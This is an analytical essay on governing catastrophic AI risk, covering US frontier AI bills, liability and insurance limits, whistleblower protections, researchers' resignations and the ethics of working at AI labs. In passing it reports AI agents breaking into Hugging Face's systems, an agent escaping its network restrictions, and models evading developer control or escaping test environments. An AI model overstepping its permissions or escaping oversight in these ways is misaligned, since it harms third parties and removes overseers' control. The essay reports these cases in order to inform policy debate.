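| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revised in November | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Licensed private organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Announced December 3 | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Government evaluators inside companies |

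**The FRONTIER Act.** The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a rule for how much risk is acceptable, which the laws in force lack. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is the cost-benefit approach that Jones uses, with no separate limit on the risk to protect the people who bear it.

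Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits. If a catastrophe would do $800 trillion of harm, the earlier figure for 800 million deaths, the model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 0.025 percent. But read literally, the rule would also accept a model that was certain to cause a $1 billion accident, because the benefits are 200 times larger. A verifier might well reject that reading. British nuclear law avoids the problem by capping the risk before anyone weighs the cost of further safeguards.

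The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary could then suspend or limit the model's development, release or internal use. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one could generally last up to 90 days and be renewed. Wilfully violating an order could bring ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day.

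The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but doesn't specify how probable the harm has to be. Verifiers may be able to apply that definition to a model caught attacking a power grid. It's harder to apply to AI that gradually takes over the research on its own successors, since no single day has to look more dangerous than the one before. Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

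Schiff's bill, the **MONITOR Act**, would set up a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The developer would carry the burden of proof, as an applicant for a nuclear licence does, because nobody would have to discover an emergency first. The bill's weakness is that approval before release comes too late if a model escapes or speeds up dangerous research while the company is still using it internally.

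Under the third proposal, the **SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally or externally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

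The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. CAISI could require human oversight too, and together these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. This proposal comes closer than any other to addressing the overall risk that Hubinger estimated.

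The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly over the decade it covers, about 1.5 percentage points would fall within those 18 months.

The bills also differ on whether the government or private firms should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another regulatory proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to pass tests is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Private verifiers could expand more easily, but they would compete for business from the companies they judge.

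### What the companies would prefer

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

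The thresholds resemble California's, but California uses 50 deaths to set when a company's duties to assess and report begin, while Anthropic's draft bars the government from intervening below that number. The word "imminent" limits intervention further. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft would be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

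Hashim's criticism is fair when applied to slow-moving dangers. Anthropic could reply that officials with a vague power to block models might use it to punish a company they dislike, and that a narrow definition protects against this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another possible bargain, a September Senate draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and the federal government a power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

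### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator sets a limit. Under American negligence law, a company can be liable for harm that reasonable care would have avoided. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in which a defendant was careless if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. This is the break-even calculation from earlier, except that a court makes it after the accident.

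Internal risk estimates could become evidence against the company that made them. If staff had put the chance of an accident at 10 percent, the company could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff not to write such numbers down, which is one reason for rules like Europe's that require companies to record their estimates.

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and such a rule would presumably let a victim like Hugging Face recover its losses.

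Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets faces two dangers and, for each, could buy a safeguard that halves the probability.

| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 billion | $800 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $80 billion |
| Most the company could pay | $10 billion | $500 billion |
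| Expected liability per year | $100 million | $50 million |
| Value of the safeguard to the company | $50 million | $25 million |
| Value of the safeguard to everyone | $50 million | $40 billion |

The company has the right incentive to guard against the accident. It will spend up to $50 million a year on the safeguard, which is what the safeguard is worth to everyone. For the catastrophe, it will spend only up to $25 million on a safeguard worth $40 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns. It would therefore give the catastrophe lower priority than the accident. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

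Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer would charge at least $100 million a year to cover the accident, and it could offer a discount to companies with better safeguards. That would put a price on risk before anyone got hurt, and the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the danger. But no insurer could cover the catastrophe, because human extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, and the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together have less than $1 trillion of capital.

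The nuclear industry faced this problem decades ago. American reactor operators must carry $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, and Congress decides on any further compensation. Reactors also need licences, because the government doesn't rely on insurance premiums to prevent the worst accidents.

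Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse. In the example, accidents are a hundred times as frequent as catastrophes, so each accident would have to cost the company an extra

$80 billion / 0.01 = $8 trillion

to cover the expected harm from catastrophe. The company has only $500 billion. With the same probabilities, the method could cover a catastrophe of up to about $49 trillion, provided that courts were willing to bankrupt a company over what might have happened. It would do more for disasters that kill thousands or even millions of people than for extinction.

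The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes the blueprint it reviewed for not explaining how liability for severe harm would work. The blueprint stated liability as a single principle, even though liability was supposed to give the other obligations their force.

### What investors learn

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about the main risks to their business. They don't have to assign probabilities, and they describe the risks from the shareholders' point of view. For example, Microsoft warned in its 2024 annual report that AI products with unintended consequences could damage its brand and reputation. The report gives no estimate of how likely the products were to harm other people.

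Disclosure rules, more or less by design, give a company little reason to distinguish between a disaster that bankrupts it and one that also kills a million strangers, because a shareholder loses about as much in either case.

A risk estimate could still matter in a securities lawsuit. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in a share offering can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. For example, a company selling shares might state that it considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely, without mentioning that the head of its alignment team has put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Investors might have a case, especially if the company based its statement on that team's work. However, they could sue only after losing money in some event less severe than extinction, and the company could answer that one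 employee's forecast about the whole industry had little bearing on its shares.

### Whether states are already obliged to act

Governments might have a duty to regulate AI even if their legislatures have passed no laws on it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

The three law professors combine two legal ideas. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying preventive measures when an activity threatens serious and irreversible harm. The professors consider this a general principle of international law that also applies outside environmental cases. The right to life, which human rights treaties protect, requires states to act against threats to people's lives, including threats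 from private companies. If both claims are right, a government can't excuse inaction by pointing out that experts disagree about p(doom).

The European Court of Human Rights has held a state responsible for failing to act on a credible warning, even though the authorities couldn't have known that the disaster would happen. In 1991 an expert report warned the Turkish authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip next to a slum in Istanbul. They did little, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the court found that the state had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities through licensing and supervision.

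The argument also has to go well beyond the facts of this case. The experts had identified a specific hazard at the tip, caused by a well-understood gas. Druzin and colleagues start from general agreement that the risk of extinction by AI is "non-zero", which is also true of many other threats. Human rights bodies usually ask whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable. AI researchers' estimates are better evidence of that than a non-zero risk alone, but the article cites them carelessly. It describes a survey in which over a third of language researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, then attributes to "these respondents" odds of 10 percent or more, which come from a survey of different people.

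The legal status of the precautionary principle is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scholars still debate its exact scope. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. And precaution doesn't always justify delay. A government that agreed with Bostrom could argue that slowing AI also threatens lives, by postponing medical advances.

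Even if states do have the duty, it probably wouldn't require any particular limit on risk. Duties to protect life generally require a state to take reasonable measures, but leave it wide discretion over which ones. A government could point to a transparency law like California's and claim to have done enough.

Enforcement is weakest where most frontier AI is built. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it, but declared that the treaty's provisions can't be enforced directly in American courts. The European Court of Human Rights has no authority over either country. It does have authority over Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and could hear a complaint that the British government had ignored credible warnings about AI. The applicant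 would first have to persuade the court that they were personally a victim of a risk that all of humanity shares.

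## What people who work on AI should do if they believe the estimates

Frontier AI laws apply to companies, and none requires researchers to stop working on a technology they think could kill everyone. Employees have to decide for themselves whether to stop. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers who agreed about the danger made different choices: Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger stayed.

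### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had done this research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on September 8. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

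In some of his posts, Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In others, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to build powerful AI first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

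paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes two further posts. In one, Coxon objected to a private company starting the last phase of AI development on its own authority, and in the other he suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

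In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there start to own their shares after six months, so he left with none. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, and a ban on improving models would presumably reduce its value. His finances therefore give little reason to doubt his sincerity, though they have no bearing on whether he was right.

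### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. He gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent and said Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

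Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely literal extinction was but described the pace of development as "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of survival.

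These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs fairly, although they aren't a representative sample, because people who disagreed had less reason to post. They add little evidence that the beliefs are correct, since the people who replied work in the same few companies, read much the same research and talk to one another.

### What critics made of both choices

Reporters who cover AI wanted more from Coxon. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no legislation. She quoted another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he revealed nothing that was not already public. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definitive conclusion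 after "six weeks on the job", a post that Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces. (By Coxon's own account it was four months.)

Coxon's main claim was that the whole enterprise is too dangerous and that the people running it know this. Documents would matter a great deal if he had instead accused Anthropic of breaking its own rules. Hubinger's reply was better evidence that they know of the danger than a leaked email could have been. But neither Coxon nor Hubinger explained how AI would kill everyone, and Hamiel (2026) is right to insist on that question in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*.

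Hamiel also thinks AI companies welcome such warnings, because investors will conclude that a product able to end humanity must be powerful. The companies could welcome them even if every employee is sincere. But this explanation fits this episode poorly, since an advertisement wouldn't normally include the head of alignment science admitting that the company has no plan for making its future product safe.

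The people who stayed faced criticism too. Zeteo asked what had taken them so long, whether producing a plan wasn't Hubinger's own job, and whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their equity once Anthropic's shares were on sale. The complaint about the missing plan is unfair if the problem is as hard as Hubinger thinks. The complaint about delay is partly fair. Hubinger had already published an essay calling alignment unsolved, but the number became public only because a colleague resigned.

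### Earlier departures

Anthropic itself exists because a group of people left OpenAI in 2021. Several later departures were also connected with safety.

| When | Who left | Company | Reason or warning | Views of the announcement on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Wanted to speak freely about risk | — |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Left amid disputes over safety | — |
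| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | about 1 million |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Labs are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million |

People who leave an AI company can remain in the race to build advanced AI. Anthropic's founders created another frontier developer, Sutskever started a company that aims to build superintelligence, and Leike went to work for Anthropic. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

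Judging by the view counts, the effect of a public resignation is very hard to predict. paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread because senior colleagues confirmed them. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing, because opposition to data centres had turned many Americans against the industry by the summer of 2026. Sharma's letter was also less focused. Gizmodo noted that Sharma blamed a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so 169 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

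Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. It's harder to find a decision that Coxon changed. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and OpenAI halted training on September 20 in response to an agent's escape from its network restrictions.

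### The case for working inside

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith makes an unusually candid case for joining a frontier developer. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In 2025 he took a job at Anthropic helping write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.

He puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying the future of the human species, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that its benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of these companies try. He joined because "working there might be the best way I can help". His argument has three main steps:

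1. Frontier developers can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well. They can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, show the evidence to governments and set better standards for the industry.
2. Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he thinks their value outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.
3. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, one employee's work there could still do more good than harm.

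Carlsmith also raises an objection to his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't help with those. He replies that some danger remains even when a system obeys, and that his background suits him to this work.

One reader commented that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and asked why Carlsmith didn't work towards an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith and the first reader had weighed the same considerations differently. The treaty question deserves a better answer, because a job can do some good and still do less than the alternative. Carlsmith accepts this and says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't explain his thinking.

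He took some precautions. Anthropic agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there, and he would consider losing that freedom in practice a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or absorb a fall in the value of the shares.

### Refusing tasks and speaking bluntly

An employee can stay and refuse to do the most dangerous work. Coxon asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Someone who answers no could decline that task and keep doing others, and so keep their influence and access to information.

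Refusal works much better in groups. If a training run needs any six members of a ten-person team, the company can go ahead if four refuse, but not if five do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. More than 1,100 staff at frontier companies signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, so there may be enough people for a collective refusal, although people risk far less by signing a petition than by refusing an assignment.

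Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants people to say what they believe "loudly and often". In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will treat fears as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of them, whereas "people respond well when you speak to them with courage". At one dinner, the other guests could only bring themselves to suggest to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry.

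Soares thinks watered-down proposals can backfire. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be more explicit about extinction. One drafter thought a milder bill might have become law. Soares thought politicians opposed SB 1047 because they took it for ordinary regulation, and that a bill requiring annual reports looks suspicious if its supporters believe everyone could die. He admits the episode doesn't settle the disagreement, since both of them could explain the bill's failure.

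Soares's other evidence comes from requests to endorse the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. This is encouraging for his view, but the group is very small, and most of the elected officials and AI workers he asked declined to comment. Carlsmith raises a drawback that Soares says less about. He argues that if Anthropic's technical views on misalignment are unusually credible because it is an industry leader, it should use its "crying danger" points wisely.

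Researchers who joined a lab to make AI safer have a particular reason to speak publicly. Ishual and Bagiński write in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many of them would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race. If they never say so, outsiders may infer from their presence at the company that the experts are content with how things are going. Researchers who would oppose a ban can still say how large they think the risk is.

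### What the law and employment contracts allow

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. Without effective government oversight, they argued, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked companies for four commitments:

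- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or take away vested equity because of such criticism
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

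The first request came from recent experience at OpenAI. A month earlier, Vox had revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the policy and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. According to Carlsmith, it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

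People who resign still normally give up any shares that haven't vested. Coxon saw an advantage in this, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

California has since met part of the second request. Its SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The table roughly outlines the legal position of an employee in California.

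| What the employee does | Protection |
|---|---|
| Reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency | Strong, for any employee |
| Reports a catastrophic danger that may break no law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Strong, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Reports a suspected securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Strong, and a confidentiality agreement can't prevent it |
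| Calls publicly for a pause or a new law | Uncertain; state rules on political activity may help |
| Publishes confidential documents | Weak, and the company may sue |

SB 53's protection for people who report dangers probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, because his job was pretraining. It doesn't cover anyone's posts on X. A general belief that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would also fit the law's "specific and substantial" standard poorly, but evidence that a particular model had escaped its test environment could qualify. Critics who fault Coxon for publishing no emails are asking for the kind of disclosure the law protects least.

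European rules go further. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent or manifest. A researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the directive. In the United States, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would protect AI workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers to the government.

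### If someone else would do the job anyway

Coxon's colleagues could tell him that his resignation made no difference, because Anthropic would hire another pretraining researcher. This is the replaceability argument. To assess it, a person has to compare what they add to safety and speed with what a replacement would add.

Suppose a person's work raises the probability of extinction by *v* because it speeds up AI development, and lowers it by *s* because it makes AI safer. For the replacement, the figures are *v*′ and *s*′. The company has a chance *f* of finding a replacement. If the person would otherwise have taken a different job and lowered the risk by *o* there, the effect of taking this one is

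Δ = (*v* − *s*) − *f* × (*v*′ − *s*′) + *o*.

A negative result means that taking the job makes extinction less likely. The figures in the table are invented. Not counting *f*, the first six columns of numbers are in millionths, so a 2 means a change of two in a million.

| | *v* | *s* | *v*′ | *s*′ | *f* | *o* | Δ | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 16,000 fewer |
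| The same person, with a good job offer outside | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | +1 | 8,000 more |
| Capability researcher | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 8,000 more |
| The same person, if nobody could replace them | 7 | 1 | — | — | 0 | 0 | +6 | 48,000 more |

The safety researcher lowers the risk by three in a million, but a replacement would have lowered it by one in a million, so the researcher's net effect is a reduction of two in a million. Taking the outside offer into account reverses this result.

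The capability researcher, who works on making models more powerful, cares more about safety than the replacement does and is also better at the job. In this example, the harm from the researcher's extra speed outweighs the benefit of the extra care, so the researcher can do more damage than a less skilled replacement who is indifferent to safety.

The assumption that somebody else would do the job is often too strong. Frontier companies compete for a small number of top researchers, and a company that loses one may not find a replacement. If it does, the replacement leaves another post, perhaps at a rival lab or in safety research, and a full calculation would include the effects there.

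Häggström calculated that changing the risk of human extinction by one in a million changes the expected number of deaths by 8,000. One person's work could plausibly have an effect of that size. If 10,000 people contributed equally to a 10 percent risk, each one's share would be ten in a million. A researcher therefore can't dismiss the question because the effect is small. What the researcher should do depends on whether their work raises or lowers the risk, and rarely on whether the figure is 8,000 or 80,000.

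Whether a job raises or lowers the risk is also the hardest part of its effect to know. Suppose a researcher thinks a job is 60 percent likely to lower the risk by two in a million and 40 percent likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected result is 3,200 fewer deaths. If those chances were reversed, it would be 3,200 more. A salary and a large block of shares give the researcher a strong reason to conclude that the job lowers the risk, so it would be sensible to ask someone without a stake in the company to check the reasoning.

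The same calculation applies to Thomas's offer to burn his equity. Raising the chance of survival by 1 percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, but no individual can trade their equity for a change that large. If giving up $8 million in shares made a researcher independent enough to lower the risk by one in a million, however, it would cost $1,000 per expected life saved, several times less than the best global health charities spend to save a life.

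### Complicity

Many philosophers conclude that people are responsible for what they take part in, even if refusing would not have changed the outcome. A hired killer, for example, is not excused because the client would have found someone else.

Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. He hears of a job in a laboratory that makes them. If he refuses it, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with greater zeal. If only consequences matter, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning ignores an important fact, that George would be giving his working life to a project he thinks is wrong.

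George's situation is close to that of a capability researcher with a high p(doom). The comparison is weaker for safety researchers, who are trying to prevent the harm. A doctor who treats patients in a refugee camp run by a militia helps the militia a little, but is far less culpable than someone who repairs its weapons. In AI, though, it can be hard to tell safety work from capability work. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a safety method, and it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

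Complicity also requires that the company is doing something wrong. An employee who thinks it is legitimate to impose this risk without the public's consent has no wrongdoing to be complicit in. Carlsmith can't use that defence, because he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose the risk. He separates the question of whether working at a harmful institution has good consequences from whether it is permissible. He has a "reasonably strong intuition" that it is permissible for some safety researchers he knows, including Hubinger. An intuition about one's future colleagues is weak support, though most people would probably have the same intuition about the doctor.

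Complicity makes more sense as a matter of degree, because the argument taken to its limit would also condemn the company's cleaners and everyone who pays for a subscription. A person is more complicit if their contribution is large, if it goes directly into the dangerous part of the work, and if they could stop it and choose not to. Replaceability can then count in someone's favour without excusing them completely. George may be right to take the job if he would slow the weapons' development, but he would need much better evidence of that than a chemist would need to justify designing a safer ventilation system.

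### What each role requires

Safety researchers have the easiest case for staying, provided their work reduces the risk and the company uses it. They should decide in advance what would make them leave, because that becomes harder to judge once they have friends at the company and own shares in it. They also need to make sure their presence doesn't reassure people more than the facts justify. Hubinger guarded against this when he said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Those at OpenAI could volunteer to write the dissent reports that the company's new guidelines require before a training run continues.

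Capability researchers who accept a 10 percent estimate need a stronger justification for their work, because it advances the technology they fear. Working carefully isn't enough if the main result is faster progress. Some believe that a careful company must stay at the frontier, and whether they should continue depends on whether that is true. The others should try to leave the most dangerous work, especially research that automates AI development. Before they consider leaving the industry, they could move to safety or computer security, where their knowledge of how models are built would be valuable.

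Executives can't use replaceability as an excuse in the same way. A pretraining researcher who leaves changes one team, but a chief executive can delay a release or move a thousand people to safety work. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked whether investors would fire Dario Amodei if Anthropic dropped out of the race. They might try, but that doesn't excuse an executive from using the power they have now. Executives also write the contracts, so if they think their staff's warnings are valuable, they can promise in writing not to punish staff for giving them.

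All three groups should tell the public honestly what they believe. Governments and voters are deciding how to regulate AI, and they can't decide well if insiders say one thing at work and another to journalists, as Coxon alleged that many executives do. Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". That is more candid than silence, but paddo points out that an essay Amodei published the day before ruled out halting training. An executive who agrees about the danger but won't halt training should explain why the risk is worth taking.

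The duty of candour doesn't require anyone to reveal trade secrets or instructions for an attack, or to give a number if they don't have one. Wolfe's admission that he didn't know his probability of extinction was as honest as Hubinger's estimate. Employees who think the danger is negligible should say that too. Anyone who gives a number should say which event and period it covers, and how they think the event could happen.

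Public statements also influence what other people say publicly. After the head of alignment science has posted "greater than 10 percent", a junior colleague may hesitate to post 0.1. A company could avoid this by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the results. The survey would also test Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority.

### People outside the companies

Outside scientists have no shares or employer to protect, so they are well placed to check what insiders say. They can ask for the mechanism behind an estimate, as Hamiel does, and then test whether each step is plausible.

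Replaceability is a better excuse for investors than for engineers, because when someone sells existing shares, another investor buys them and the company's budget hardly changes. But buying new shares in a public offering gives the company money to build with. Large shareholders can also vote and ask executives whether they stand by their staff's estimates.

Individual citizens have the least influence, and Coxon suggested little they could do. After reading his posts, a friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Some people online suggested calling legislators, which takes a few minutes. Congress now has several bills on frontier AI that callers can ask about.

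## Why companies that accept the estimates keep building

Amodei and many of his staff believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet Anthropic keeps training more capable models. Its main justification is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so the world is safer if a careful developer is at the front. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work.

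OpenAI reasons similarly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to take over more and more of its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He doubts that the research community as a whole should speed this up, but OpenAI works towards it anyway because it believes doing so is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

### When staying in the race lowers the risk

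A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose everything depends on the first AI system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. A careful company has a chance *s* of building that system before its rival. The risk of catastrophe is *r*₁ if the careful company builds it and *r*₂ if the rival does. By competing, the careful company also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety work and adds *d* to the risk.

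If the company leaves, the rival builds the system and the risk is *r*₂. If the company stays, the risk is

*s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂ + *d*.

Staying lowers the risk only if this total is below *r*₂, which means

*s* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) > *d*.

A company might have a 30 percent chance of winning, with a risk of 10 percent if it wins and 15 percent if its rival does. The left side is then 0.3 × (15 − 10), or 1.5 percentage points, so staying reduces the risk from 15 to 13.5 percent before counting any acceleration.

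A small acceleration could cancel that gain. The table assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, so reaching the decisive system sooner means facing a higher risk. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | *s* | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Risk removed by staying | Acceleration that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points | 12 months |
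| The company is the likely winner | 60% | 10% | 15% | 3 points | 25 months |
| The rival is reckless | 30% | 10% | 30% | 6 points | 25 months |
| The company is only slightly more careful | 30% | 14% | 15% | 0.3 points | 2 months |
| Racing makes the company less careful | 30% | 13% | 15% | 0.6 points | 5 months |

If research reduced the risk by a quarter each year, a little over four months of acceleration would cancel the gain in the top row.

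The bottom row is a problem for any company that makes this argument. To keep a good chance of winning, it has to keep up with its rivals, and that may mean testing less or releasing sooner. If it does, the company's own risk rises towards theirs, and it loses the advantage that justified competing.

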